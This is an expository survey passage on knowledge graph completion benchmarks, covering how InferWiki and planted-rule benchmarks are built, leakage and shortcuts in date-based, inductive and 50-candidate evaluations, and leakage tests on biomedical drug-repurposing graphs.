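The rule is wrong about stepmothers, so AnyBURL also gives it a confidence, which *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (2023) describes as a measure of how often the rule holds in the graph. AnyBURL estimates it by sampling walks that match the premises and checking whether the graph contains the conclusion. If 100 sampled families match and the graph lists the wife as the mother in 70 of them, the confidence is about 0.7. The other 30 may include both stepmothers and mothers who aren't recorded as such, so a low confidence can come from a bad rule or an incomplete graph.

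AnyBURL also learns rules without premises, which predict the same entity whatever the query. These rules amount to guessing by frequency, so a rule-based model can benefit from skewed relations, as happened on FB15k-237.

### Building InferWiki

Cao and colleagues started from a September 2019 copy of Wikidata and worked as follows:

1. They extracted a large set of 8.6 million triples for mining rules and a smaller set of 1.3 million for the dataset itself. They kept the two apart so that a rule miner trained on InferWiki could not easily recover the rules behind it.
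2. They ran AnyBURL on the large set for 500 seconds. It found 251,317 rules, and they kept the 168,996 with a confidence above 0.1.
3. Wherever a rule's premises matched triples in the smaller set, they put the premises in the training set and the conclusion in the test set, even if Wikidata did not contain the conclusion.
4. They lengthened some chains by replacing a premise with other triples that imply it. For example, "LeBron is Bronny's father" can give way to "LeBron is Bryce's father" and "Bronny is Bryce's brother".
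5. They removed some test triples of the most common kinds, to balance the patterns and path lengths.

Half of the test triples then went into a validation set. The full version, InferWiki64k, has 64,718 entities, 782,243 training triples and 7,747 true test triples. InferWiki16k is a denser extract with 16,288 entities and 3,398 true test triples. It keeps only true triples whose path has a confidence of at least 0.6.

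The longest chain in the test set has nine steps, up from four before lengthening. One seven-step chain shows that Agnese and Lucia are sisters by going through five other siblings and a shared mother. The chain is valid if all the siblings are full siblings.

Cao and colleagues describe every test triple as inferable, but a rule with a confidence of 0.1 is right only about one time in ten, which is a weak basis for inference. For comparison, *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025) tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 when choosing mined rules. Each true test triple in InferWiki64k is guaranteed to have some path of evidence in the training data, but a careful reasoner might still refuse to draw the conclusion. InferWiki16k comes closer to the aim of making every test triple inferable.

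About half of the paths have only one step. These use a symmetric relation, an inverse relation or a broader relation, so one training triple already contains the answer. Cao and colleagues knew that other datasets remove such cases to avoid leakage, but they argue that learning these patterns is essential to inference and that only the number of cases needs controlling. In one of their examples, the fact that Amravati is the capital of Amravati district is inferred from a triple stating that the district's capital is Amravati. As with other inverse pairs, this prediction is useful only if Wikidata often has one triple without the other.

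### True, false and unknown

Cao and colleagues automatically labelled a derived triple true if Wikidata contained it. Annotators labelled the remaining 4,053. They first decided whether each statement was correct, using any source they liked, and counted it as incorrect if they found no support. They then compared each incorrect statement with only the triples provided with it, and labelled it "false" if those triples contradicted it and "unknown" otherwise.

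In one "false" example, the training data record that Renzo was born in Rome and that Roberto is his sibling, while the test triple gives another birthplace for Roberto. A model has to reject the triple by assuming that Roberto was also born in Rome and applying the rule that a person has only one birthplace. An "unknown" example states that Mary works in London. The training data seem to support this because Carl works there and belongs to the same political party as Mary. These statements are mistakes produced by rules, unlike CoDEx's hard negatives, which come from embedding models.

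The label "unknown" has an unusual meaning here, because all of these statements are actually false. Under the open-world assumption, an unknown triple could also be true. A model with evidence from another source that Mary never worked in London would label the triple false and be marked wrong.

Most of the triples labelled "false" in InferWiki64k came from random corruption rather than from rules. Its validation and test sets contain 3,290 unknown triples, which leaves at most 763 of the 4,053 annotated triples for the other labels. The dataset has 12,187 false triples, so at least 94% of them must come from the random corruption that Cao and colleagues used to add more. They corrupted true test triples only in relations that usually allow one answer, such as place of birth. When they checked a sample by hand, 15.7% of the labels were wrong. They therefore ran the three-way test only on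 InferWiki16k, where people had verified all the false test triples.

ConvE classified 89.7% of InferWiki16k's test triples correctly when "unknown" counted as false and 80.3% when it was a separate label. TuckER's accuracy fell further, from 86.1% to 70.9%. Always answering "true" would score about 50% in either test, because half of the test triples are true. Most of the models' mistakes were on the annotated triples, and few were on the randomly corrupted ones.

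### Scores by pattern and path length

The table shows the share of tail queries in InferWiki64k for which each model ranked the right answer first.

| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy | Composition | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.0% | 4.9% | 47.9% | 21.1% | 29.6% |
| ComplEx | 13.0% | 27.9% | 50.2% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| RotatE | 19.1% | 24.6% | 69.4% | 47.7% | 61.0% |
| ConvE | 55.8% | 66.8% | 85.5% | 60.2% | 78.4% |
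| TuckER | 52.7% | 61.2% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 75.3% |
| AnyBURL | 78.2% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 80.9% |

"Hierarchy" means that one relation implies a broader one with the same head and tail. In YAGO3-10, for example, playing for a club implies affiliation with it. Embedding models do best on this pattern, probably because they can give the two relations similar vectors. "Composition" is a chain of two or more triples.

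TransE scores zero on symmetry because it tends to rank the query entity itself first, which also explains its poor Hits@1 on WN18RR. The low scores of RotatE and ComplEx are more surprising, because both answer nearly all symmetric queries correctly on WN18RR. One possible reason is that WN18RR's training set contains most symmetric facts in both directions, while InferWiki moves many of the reversed copies to the test set. Differences in training may also matter, because Cao and colleagues ran TransE, ComplEx and RotatE in one software library and the two stronger embedding models in their original code. The table is therefore better evidence about which patterns are hard for a given model than about which model is best.

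Hits@1 generally falls as the path gets longer, but with large fluctuations. Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the fluctuations. A recorded path may not be the shortest, so a "six-step" triple could have an undiscovered two-step route. Short paths also involve more rare relations, which are difficult for other reasons. Because shorter routes may exist, path length is only an upper limit on the number of steps a model needs.

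### The inferable third of CoDEx-M

Cao and colleagues also applied their rules to CoDEx-M. They left its training set unchanged and kept only the validation and test triples for which they found a path. This left 7,050 of 20,622 triples, or 34%. Safavi and Koutra's earlier rule analysis had found symmetry or composition in 20.56% of CoDEx-M's triples. Cao and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they used more rules.

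The other 66% are still partly predictable. TuckER's MRR on the inferable third is 0.451, while the best score on all of CoDEx-M in 2020 was 0.337. A model with both scores would have an MRR of about 0.28 on the triples without a path. Even if it scored 0.6 on the inferable third, it would need 0.20 on the rest to reach the same overall score. The two figures come from separate training runs, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is far above what guessing among 17,050 entities would give. Answer frequencies and similarities between entities are also evidence, and a search for rule paths misses much of it. David and Florida may be an example, since a populous state is a reasonable guess for an American's location.

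All the embedding models except ComplEx scored higher on the inferable triples than Safavi and Koutra's versions had on the full test. ComplEx's MRR fell from 0.337 to 0.252, even though the training data were the same and the test should have been easier, which again suggests that the two groups trained their models differently. Two of the published results contain errors. RotatE's MRR (0.352) is lower than its Hits@1 (47.6%), which is impossible because each answer ranked first contributes 1 to both averages. TransE's MRR is also too low for its Hits@1 and Hits@10.

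### Planting rules in a graph

*Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for testing whether models learn rules. First, for a model to be able to learn a rule, the training set must contain cases in which the rule's premises and conclusion both appear, and it must also contain the premises of every true test triple. Second, the false examples in both the training and test sets must include conclusions of the wrong rules that a model might learn instead.

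Their way of meeting these requirements starts from an existing graph and has three steps:

1. **Generate rules.** A program fills in a pattern with relations from the graph and keeps the rules whose premises match most often. If the conclusion needs a new relation, the program picks one at random.
2. **Apply the rules.** The entire original graph goes into the training set. The program derives new triples from it, samples a fixed number per rule, and splits these 8:1:1 between training, validation and test.
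3. **Generate false examples**, one for each true one.

For symmetry in the Freebase data, Liu and colleagues used 50 rules and 200 new triples per rule. Of these 10,000 triples, 8,000 went into training and 1,000 each into validation and test. No test triple comes from the original graph, so any leaks already in the graph don't affect the test.

The table lists the seven patterns. R, S, T, P and Q stand for relations, and the variables in the last two patterns must all be different entities.

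| Pattern | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, R, y) | (y, R, x) |
| Inversion | (x, R, y) | (y, S, x) |
| Hierarchy | (x, R, y) | (x, S, y) |
| Composition | (x, R, y), (y, S, z) | (x, T, z) |
| Intersection | (x, R, y), (x, S, y) | (x, T, y) |
| Triangle | (x, R, y), (x, S, z), (y, T, z) | (x, P, y) |
| Diamond | (x, R, y), (x, S, z), (y, T, w), (z, P, w) | (x, Q, y) |

The researchers built 37 benchmarks from the triples of FB15k-237 and WN18RR and from LUBM, a synthetic graph with 107 ready-made rules.

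### Parent, mother and the wrong rule

Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for better false examples with the rule that if x is a parent of y and gave birth to y, then x is the mother of y. A model might instead learn that every parent is a mother. This simpler rule fails only on fathers. It gets all the true examples right because anyone who meets both conditions is a parent.

Suppose the graph records Eva and Tom as Ann's parents and states that Eva gave birth to her. (The names are invented.) The next table shows a false example that each method can produce. The last column shows how a model that has learned the simpler rule would classify each example.

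| Method | How it works | False example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | replaces an entity with any other | (Eva, mother of, Boston) | rejects |
| Relevance-based sampling | combines entities that occur in the rules' premises | (Ann, mother of, Tom) | rejects |
| Position-aware corruption | replaces an entity with one that occurs in the same position of the relation | (Rosa, mother of, Ann), where Rosa is another child's mother | rejects |
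| Query-guided sampling | removes a premise and applies the simplified rule | (Tom, mother of, Ann) | accepts |

Only Tom's triple exposes the mistake. Random corruption would almost never produce that triple, since it would have to pick Tom out of all the entities in the graph. On the intersection pattern in the Freebase data, eight systems had an average AUC of 96.0% with random corruption, where guessing gives 50%. With Liu and colleagues' own three methods, the average was 91.7% for relevance-based sampling, 89.3% for position-aware corruption and 85.6% for query-guided sampling. The ranking of the systems also changed. BoxE, an embedding model that represents relations as boxes, was first with position-aware corruption and sixth with query-guided sampling.

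Query-guided sampling can also label a true statement false. It removes each premise in turn, so it also applies the rule "if x gave birth to y, then x is the mother of y". If the graph records that Rosa gave birth to Leo but not that she is his parent, the method can produce (Rosa, mother of, Leo) as a false example.

A further difficulty is that the benchmark includes only a sample of each rule's conclusions. As the paper describes the procedure, a false example only has to be absent from the sets of true examples, so some conclusions that were not sampled could appear as false. The sampling also makes the rules look weak in training. A Freebase relation that had no reversed copies before gets 160 of them in the training set, while the average relation in the graph has about 1,300 triples. A model that estimates confidence as AnyBURL does would give the new symmetry rule low confidence,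 because the rule would fail most of the time.

### Results on the planted rules

The table gives the AUC of six of the eight systems on the Freebase benchmarks. R-GCN is a neural network that computes an entity's vector from its neighbours' vectors. The last column also includes DistMult and another rule miner, RuleN.

| Pattern | TransE | RotatE | ComplEx | BoxE | R-GCN | AnyBURL | Mean of eight |
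|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 47.0% | 86.8% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 85.5% |
| Inversion | 90.1% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 94.2% | 84.3% | 93.9% | 88.1% |
| Hierarchy | 90.1% | 91.9% | 81.3% | 94.9% | 84.5% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Composition | 86.9% | 88.1% | 68.6% | 90.1% | 73.6% | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| Intersection | 87.1% | 89.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 85.6% |
| Triangle | 91.7% | 93.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 85.3% |
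| Diamond | 77.9% | 83.4% | 64.2% | 77.5% | 86.6% | 67.8% | 75.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all systems do much better on symmetry, inversion and hierarchy than on composition, triangles and diamonds. The averages support this clearly only for diamonds. The last three rows use query-guided false examples, while the others use position-aware ones. The paper compares the two kinds on only one pattern, where the position-aware ones were easier. On the WordNet benchmarks, composition (a two-step chain) was no harder than symmetry (a reversed copy), with an average AUC of 93.1% for both.

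The results match theory only in part. TransE cannot represent symmetry exactly and does worse than guessing on Freebase, but its AUC for symmetry on WordNet is 98.8%. This is possible because the classification test, unlike ranking, doesn't include the query entity as a rival answer. RotatE does well on hierarchy, which in theory it cannot represent. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gives the two relations in a hierarchy the same vector, which makes each imply the other. If so, RotatE has also learned the false converse rule, which the test does not penalise heavily.

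AnyBURL's failure on diamonds is easier to explain, because its rules can be inspected. It accepted 99.9% of the true triples, but its precision of 57.9% implies that it also accepted about 73% of the false ones. It learned the exact form of over 95% of the planted symmetry, inversion and hierarchy rules, 34% of the composition rules, and none of the intersection, triangle or diamond rules, which it cannot express. Its rules still derived everything that 90.5% of the intersection rules and 99.5% of the triangle rules would derive. Like the model that treats every parent as a mother, it had learned simpler versions with premises missing.

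Other researchers have used planted rules to test what neural networks learn. A rule is "sound" for a network if the network accepts the conclusion whenever the premises are in its input. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) used the method of Liu and colleagues to add symmetry and hierarchy rules to FB15k-237 and WN18RR, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. Its main finding was that the networks still did not learn sound rules. In one experiment in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025), a network classified 85% of test triples correctly, but only 52% of the planted rules were sound for it, and so were more than 26,000 other rules with two premises. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule, even in a benchmark built around that rule.

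### Liu and colleagues' objections to InferWiki

Liu and colleagues argue that InferWiki meets neither of their requirements. It puts premises in the training set and conclusions in the test set, so, they say, a model has no examples of the two together from which to learn the rule. They also object to its false examples, which are generated by random corruption and then filtered by annotators.

The objection about training is overstated. AnyBURL can learn a rule only from examples that contain both the premises and the conclusion, yet it ranked the right tail first for 78% of the symmetric test triples in InferWiki64k. Unless Cao and colleagues gave it the rules from their larger set, which they don't report doing, the training set must contain many such examples. This is plausible, since a conclusion of one rule is often a premise of another. But unlike Liu and colleagues' method, InferWiki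 doesn't ensure that every rule has such examples, so a low score could mean that a model had too few examples to learn a rule.

Liu and colleagues are mostly right about the triples labelled "false", since at least 94% of those in InferWiki64k come from random corruption. But their description leaves out the "unknown" triples, which were inferred with mined rules but which annotators found to be incorrect. A model scores worse on these if it applies rules that are too general, such as the one about party members and workplaces. This is close to what Liu and colleagues ask for, but InferWiki provides the "unknown" triples only for validation and testing, so a model cannot learn from them in training.

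### Planted facts that are false

Liu and colleagues accept that their rules, such as "if x speaks y, then x is located in y", may make no sense. They say they want to test whether a system can learn a pattern, whatever the relations mean.

The WordNet benchmark for symmetry contains 10,000 new triples from five rules, one per relation. Each rule is limited to 2,000 triples, so each relation must have supplied 2,000 new reversed triples. WordNet's truly symmetric relations could not have supplied that many, because the graph already contains nearly all of their reversed triples. The rules must therefore apply to relations that have a direction, almost certainly including hypernym, so the benchmark can list "cat" and "feline" each as a broader term for the other.

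This may be harmless for a model that starts with no knowledge and treats relation names as arbitrary labels. A language model that reads the names would have good reason to reject such triples, and the benchmark would count that as an error. The original graph also stays in the training set, and its real regularities may conflict with the planted rules. Scores on these benchmarks therefore measure how well a system learns patterns from examples, and they can't predict how accurately it would complete Freebase or WordNet. InferWiki avoids this problem because each of its true triples is either in Wikidata or confirmed by an annotator.

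### Do rule-made tests favour rule-based models?

Cao and colleagues warn that AnyBURL may have an unfair advantage on InferWiki, because it supplied the rules used to build the test set. If so, its lead over embedding models should be larger there than on ordinary benchmarks. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) reports Hits@1 for AnyBURL and ConvE, an embedding model, on three ordinary benchmarks.

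| Dataset | ConvE | AnyBURL | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferWiki64k | 47.5% | 55.9% | 8.4 |
| InferWiki16k | 67.8% | 71.4% | 3.6 |
| CoDEx-M, inferable triples | 36.9% | 39.4% | 2.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 21.9% | 25.4% | 3.5 |
| WN18RR | 39.0% | 45.5% | 6.5 |
| YAGO3-10 | 39.9% | 48.5% | 8.5 |

AnyBURL's lead over ConvE is no larger on the rule-made tests than on other tests. The comparison is rough, since different researchers trained ConvE, but it gives no sign of a strong bias toward rule miners. On Liu and colleagues' Freebase benchmarks, a rule miner has the best AUC on only two of the seven patterns. The query-guided false examples put rule miners at a disadvantage, because they don't train on false examples, as the other systems do.

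### Patterns that nobody chose

A test set built from rules can only cover the patterns that its makers chose or their software found. AnyBURL's longer rules are mostly chains, so InferWiki does little to test intersections or diamonds. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of a related group of benchmarks for relational reasoning. These assume that a model can always find the answer by following a path of relations from one entity to the other, and some recent models have the same assumption built into their design. The paper introduces NoRA, a benchmark about family relationships in which following a path is not enough. For instance, a chain of "parent of" links can show that a person is Ann's grandparent, but showing that he is her grandfather may require a separate fact, such as that he is somebody's husband. *Generating Graph-Like Logical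 Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) extends rule mining beyond chains by generating rules whose premises form a small graph.

*Project Auto-World* (2026) uses language models to search for hard cases. The researchers kept NoRA's rules but had a language model write and improve programs that build family graphs of at most eight people. A program scored well if a trained neural network failed on its graphs. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write several such programs directly. Known measures of difficulty, such as the number of inference steps, could not fully explain why the resulting problems were hard.

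A network trained on graphs from one program got 98% of problems right on that program's graphs but only 1% right on another program's, although the same rules applied to both. When the training and test graphs came from different Claude-written programs, accuracy never exceeded 59%. A high score on a test with planted rules may therefore depend on how its makers arranged the facts, as well as on which rules they chose.

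### Letting a reasoner supply the labels

InferWiki needed people to decide which statements were false, because an ordinary knowledge graph contains nothing that could prove a triple wrong. An ontology does. It includes general statements, such as that nothing belongs to both of two classes, from which a program called a reasoner can derive contradictions. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, used reasoners to sort candidate statements into those that an ontology entails, those that it contradicts, and those that it leaves undetermined. A model should score entailed statements highest and contradictory ones lowest:

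f(contradictory) < f(undetermined) < f(entailed)

This is the three-way test that InferWiki attempted, but with proofs replacing annotators. "Undetermined" also has its proper open-world meaning here, so a statement with that label may be true.

The researchers tested seven embedding models on a small ontology about pizza and part of the Gene Ontology. TransE had the highest MRR, 0.20, on statements of the form "every C is a D" in the pizza ontology. But when paired statements included one that was undetermined and one that was contradictory, TransE failed to score the undetermined one higher in 61% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Training three of the models with contradictions instead of random false statements as negative examples reduced these errors in all 12 settings tested, but MRR fell in six of them.

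The method works only where an ontology states which classes exclude each other, and Mashkova and Hoehndorf note that some large ontologies lack such statements. The entailed statements also have limited practical value as predictions, since a reasoner can derive them without a trained model. New knowledge has to come from the undetermined statements, and a reasoner cannot establish which of these are true.

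### Removing facts that a rule can restore

Researchers have also used rules to build tests for systems in which a language model answers questions using a knowledge graph. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that many existing questions can be answered directly from a stored triple, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the system reasoned or looked it up. To build their benchmark, BRINK, they use mined rules to choose which triples to delete, and make sure the remaining triples still support the answer.

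*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) compares systems on BRINK's Wikidata questions before and after the deletions. Three earlier systems that use GPT-3.5 without special training had F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.81 on the complete graph and 0.32 to 0.40 on the incomplete one. The paper's own system, which adds an embedding model to predict missing links, fell from 0.71 to 0.52. On the complete graph, which contains all the answers, it was no better than one of the earlier systems and worse than another, so testing on that graph alone would not have shown its advantage.

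## Splits by date, by unseen entity and by real drug-repurposing cases

People use link prediction to find facts that nobody has recorded yet, often about entities that are new to the graph or poorly described in it. A random split hides facts already in the graph, mostly about well-described entities. To better match real use, some benchmarks hold out facts that editors added after a certain date, test models on entities absent from training, or take the answers from an outside source, such as a list of drugs for rare diseases.

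### Training on an old snapshot of Wikidata

The Wikidata benchmark on which Douglas and colleagues tested TransE is split by date. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) introduced it as part of a larger collection, and its current version is called ogbl-wikikg2. The benchmark uses snapshots of Wikidata from May, August and November 2015. The May triples are the training set, the triples that editors added between May and August are the validation set, and those added between August and November are the test set. The dataset has about 17 million triples in total.

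If an editor records a marriage on both spouses' pages on the same day, a split by date puts both triples in the training set or both in the test set, depending on whether the edit came before or after the cutoff. A model therefore cannot use one triple from the training set to infer the other in the test set.

A model can still answer by copying if a fact was in Wikidata by May and somebody added its inverse in the autumn. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, because anyone completing the May graph would have had the same evidence. The inverse really was missing in May, although a one-line rule could have supplied it. When a fact and its inverse were both added in the autumn, the test includes both and effectively counts one prediction twice.

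The table shows MRRs for two vector sizes.

| Model | 100 numbers per entity | 500 numbers per entity |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.426 |
| DistMult | 0.345 | 0.373 |
| ComplEx | 0.380 | 0.403 |
| RotatE | 0.253 | 0.433 |

RotatE ranks last with small vectors and first with large ones, so a comparison at one size could mislead. *Open Graph Benchmark* calls these scores extremely low, given that each correct answer competes with only 500 randomly drawn entities, compared with about 15,000 on FB15k. It gives no scores for a random split of the same graph, so we can't tell how much splitting by date affects the results. It does compare a random split with a split by species on a different task, classifying protein networks by the group of species they come from. One model was right 92.9% of the time with the random split, over 20 percentage points more than on species absent from training.

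A split by date doesn't stop a model from exploiting answer frequencies. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on ogbl-wikikg2 that learns vectors for relations and candidates but never uses the known entity, so it ranks the candidates for a relation in the same order every time. Its MRR was 0.42, almost the same as TransE's, and both scored 0.13 on the harder ranking with frequent candidates. Of the five embedding models they tried, only PairRE did convincingly better there, at 0.28. The random candidates hide this weakness because only about 10% of test queries have even one wrong candidate that suits the relation.

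Splitting by date also introduces a new bias, because editors and their software don't add facts at a steady rate and the test set contains whatever they were adding in the autumn of 2015. The relation for languages a person speaks is over-represented. It alone supplies about 0.10 of the 0.23 MRR that a frequency baseline gets on tail queries. A model tuned to this test may therefore do worse on facts added in another season.

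Many graphs also lack usable dates. The Open Graph Benchmark team wanted to split their biomedical graph, ogbl-biokg, by date, but found it too hard to establish when each experiment was done, so they kept a random split. Most of the graph's 51 relations link entities of the same type and are symmetric. If the graph stores these links in both directions, as the paper's description suggests, the random split leaks in the same way as WN18RR's. Archived versions of a database can stand in for dates. Sousa, Silva and Pesquita, in *Is there Data Leakage in Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction using Knowledge Graphs?*, trained models on archived data and tested them only on protein interactions that scientists discovered later.

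### Entities absent from training

ogbl-wikikg2 keeps only entities that were in Wikidata by May, so it can't show how a model would handle a new one. Inductive benchmarks do this. A model trains on one graph and then makes predictions in a second graph that has none of the same entities. It sees most of the second graph's triples as context and has to predict the rest. Since vectors learned for particular entities would be useless there, the model has to rely on patterns among relations, such as the rule that a film usually has the same genre as its prequel.

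Most inductive benchmarks are made from FB15k-237 or WN18RR. A program picks a few random entities and collects the triples within two links of them, taking at most 50 neighbours per step. These triples become the training graph. The program then deletes them from the original graph and repeats the procedure on the remaining triples to get the test graph.

An inductive split doesn't stop copying. The test triples are still chosen at random from the second graph, so the reversed copy of a symmetric triple can remain among the context triples, and a copying rule works on new entities as well as old ones.

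### A score that ignores the relation

In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang found a different shortcut. They ranked candidates by personalized PageRank (PPR), a measure of closeness in a graph. Imagine a walker who starts at the query's known entity and follows random links, but at each step has a fixed chance α of jumping back to the start. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

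score = α · Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ · (probability of being at the entity after k random steps)

With α = 0.15, a two-step route has a weight of 0.85² = 0.72 and a five-step route 0.85⁵ = 0.44, so nearby entities score higher. PPR involves no training. It ignores relation names, so it ranks candidates in the same order for Marie Curie's birthplace as for her native language.

PPR should be a poor method of link prediction, and on the original FB15k-237 its Hits@10 is 2.7%. But on four inductive datasets made from FB15k-237, it averages 42.7%. On ILPC-L, a larger inductive dataset, it scores 22.5%, compared with 14.6% for the best trained model. Across the 18 inductive datasets in the comparison, the best trained models score on average just 25% to 30% higher than PPR.

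The cause is the way the program cuts up the graph. Related entities usually have several short routes between them, so they stay close when the program removes some links. Unrelated entities are often connected by only a few long routes, and losing one of those pushes them much further apart. The right answer can then be identified by distance alone. Shomer and colleagues measured how much further wrong answers are from the known entity than right ones, and over 25 datasets this gap had a correlation of 0.87 with PPR's score. They also generated 51 inductive datasets from FB15k-237 with different settings. PPR's lowest average Hits@10 was 16.6%, with a setting that left a training graph of only about 7,600 triples.

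Leakage probably also explains part of the pattern. PPR scores 46.2% on the original WN18RR, where a third of the test triples have a reversed copy in training. The two entities in such a triple are direct neighbours, which is the easiest case for PPR. FB15k-237 has none of these, because Toutanova and Chen deleted every test triple whose entities were already linked in training.

To avoid the shortcut, Shomer and colleagues used clustering software to divide each graph into parts with many links inside them and few between them. One part serves as the training graph and others as test graphs, so separating them breaks fewer routes. PPR's Hits@10 fell from 21.1% to 11.2% on graphs made from CoDEx-M, and from 21.4% to 10.8% on FB15k-237 graphs that also contain new relations. On WN18RR it fell from 66.0% to an average of 45.1% across two new test graphs. PPR scores 24% on one and 66.2% on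 the other, where the best trained model gets 75.5%, so the shortcut still works there.

The new datasets changed which model scored highest. InGram, which was designed for unseen relations, led with 29.6% on the older FB15k-237 graphs with new relations. On the new datasets it scored 22.0%, behind RED-GNN (27.5%) and NBFNet (26.9%), which both pass information along paths from the known entity.

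### Fifty random candidates

Most inductive tests inflated scores further by ranking each right answer among only 50 candidates instead of all entities. GraIL, the first model in this line of work, was too slow for a full ranking, and most later papers kept its 50-candidate setup. Random guessing then gives a Hits@10 of 20%.

*Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) tests the protocol of ranking the correct answer against 50 random candidates, using a baseline that checks only whether a candidate is the right type of entity. The baseline learns rules such as "if some city is the capital of x, then x can have a currency". For the query "who is married to Paul?", it would propose everyone with a recorded birthplace. Few of the 50 random candidates are people, so checking the type can be enough to rank the correct answer in the top ten. The baseline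 had the highest average Hits@10 of the 14 methods on the inductive versions of FB15k-237.

The table puts this baseline next to PPR on the same eight datasets, four from each source. Each figure is an average Hits@10.

| Method | Candidates | FB15k-237 versions | WN18RR versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types only | 50 random | 94% | 24% |
| Entity types only | all | 30% | 1% |
| PPR (distance only) | all | 43% | 66% |
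| Best trained model per dataset | all | 66% | 73% |

Ranking all entities removes most of the benefit of knowing types but leaves the benefit of knowing distance. The type baseline fails on WordNet because the entities there are word senses with no clear types. A method that combined types with distance would presumably do better than either alone and be a fairer baseline for the trained models.

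The small candidate sets also put models in the wrong order. NodePiece describes an entity by the relations around it. On the FB15k-237 versions, it scored 0.173 higher than the rule-based AnyBURL when the candidates were random, but 0.134 lower when both models ranked all entities. With 50 candidates of the right type, it already scored 0.068 lower. Ott and colleagues suggest that NodePiece learns entity types well but not which entities are linked.

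### Removing redundant triples from biomedical graphs

Drug repurposing means finding new uses for existing drugs. As link prediction, it asks for missing triples of the form (drug, indication, disease), where an indication is a disease that the drug treats. Brière and colleagues posted their study of leakage in this task as a preprint in January 2025, and the journal *Bioinformatics* published it in August 2026. They used three graphs: ShepherdKG, BioKG and Hetionet. Their procedure for removing redundant triples has four steps:

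1. If a relation contains both (a, r, b) and (b, r, a), delete one of them. In ShepherdKG this removed 1,336,637 triples, nearly all of them links between drugs.
2. Compare every pair of relations, in both directions, and flag those that overlap by more than 80%. Flag Cartesian product relations with the same threshold. ShepherdKG had neither.
3. For relations without a direction, add each triple again in reverse under a new name, and flag the two names as redundant.
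4. Split the graph. For each validation or test triple of a flagged pair, delete its counterpart from training. For a Cartesian product relation, keep all the triples of a given head (or tail) on the same side.

To measure the leak, they compared this procedure with a version that uses a random split in step 4. The difference on ShepherdKG therefore comes entirely from the reversed triples of step 3. Removing the counterparts shrinks the training set by about 270,000 triples out of several million, which is too few to explain the large falls in score.

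ComplEx lost the most, a third of its MRR. Two other embedding models, ANALOGY and HolE, fell from 0.41 to 0.32 and from 0.39 to 0.32, respectively. On the redundant relations alone, ComplEx lost 46%, ANALOGY 32% and HolE 20%. On the other two graphs, embedding models also had large losses and graph neural networks had smaller ones.

One network, GCNmean, had a higher MRR on the redundant relations when the copies were removed (0.24, against 0.17 with them). GCNmean averages over an entity's neighbours, and Brière and colleagues suggest that the extra links dilute each neighbour's contribution. GCNmax, which takes the maximum instead, scored higher with the copies (0.49, against 0.43 without them).

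None of this made much difference to the indication relation, which has no redundant partner. The best MRR on it was 0.27, from RESCAL on the cleaned graph. A leak can therefore greatly raise a benchmark's overall score while the score on the relation people care about hardly changes. Loire and colleagues' software library includes the full procedure as an advanced setting, but its basic setting checks only for exact duplicates.

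### Shuffling which drug treats which disease

A model might also score well by favouring drugs and diseases with a high degree, or number of links. To test for this, Brière and colleagues shuffled the diseases among the indication triples and retrained the models. Each drug and disease kept its number of indications, but the pairings became random. A model that relied only on degree should have scored about the same as before.

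On ShepherdKG, RESCAL's MRR on indications fell from 0.27 to 0.02, and ANALOGY and ComplEx fell from about 0.2 to 0.02. These models had therefore learned something about particular drugs and diseases. The test rules out degree alone as the explanation for their original scores, but degree may still contribute.

On BioKG, by contrast, GCNmax had an MRR of 0.54 with the real indications and 0.50 with the shuffled ones. The indications were shuffled before the split, so the correct test answers were also random pairings, which medical knowledge can't predict. The paper's abstract reports no evidence that degree alone drives predictions, and its discussion notes that the shuffle may have preserved other structural features that the network can use. Whatever these features are, GCNmax seems to need almost no information about which drug treats which disease to get its score. A frequency baseline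 on the same test would show how much of that score comes from counting.

### Rare-disease drugs from Orphanet

For a test outside the graph, the researchers used Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, which lists 4,915 pairs of a drug and a rare disease it treats. In 829 of these pairs, both the drug and the disease are in ShepherdKG. The graph contained 164 of the 829 pairs, and the researchers deleted them. The other 665 were already missing from the graph, which makes this test closer to real use than any split of the graph itself.

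They also built two cold-start splits. In one, all of a drug's indications go to the same side of the split, so a test drug has no indications in the training data. In the other, the same holds for diseases. These drugs and diseases still appear in other training triples, such as links to proteins, so the model learns vectors for them, unlike the unseen entities in an inductive benchmark.

| Indications tested (ShepherdKG) | RESCAL MRR | RESCAL Hits@10 | ANALOGY MRR |
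|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.27 | 46% | 0.21 |
| Cold start, drugs | 0.16 | 29% | 0.09 |
| Cold start, diseases | 0.09 | not given | 0.07 |
| Orphanet pairs, after random-split training | 0.016 | 3.1% | close to 0 |

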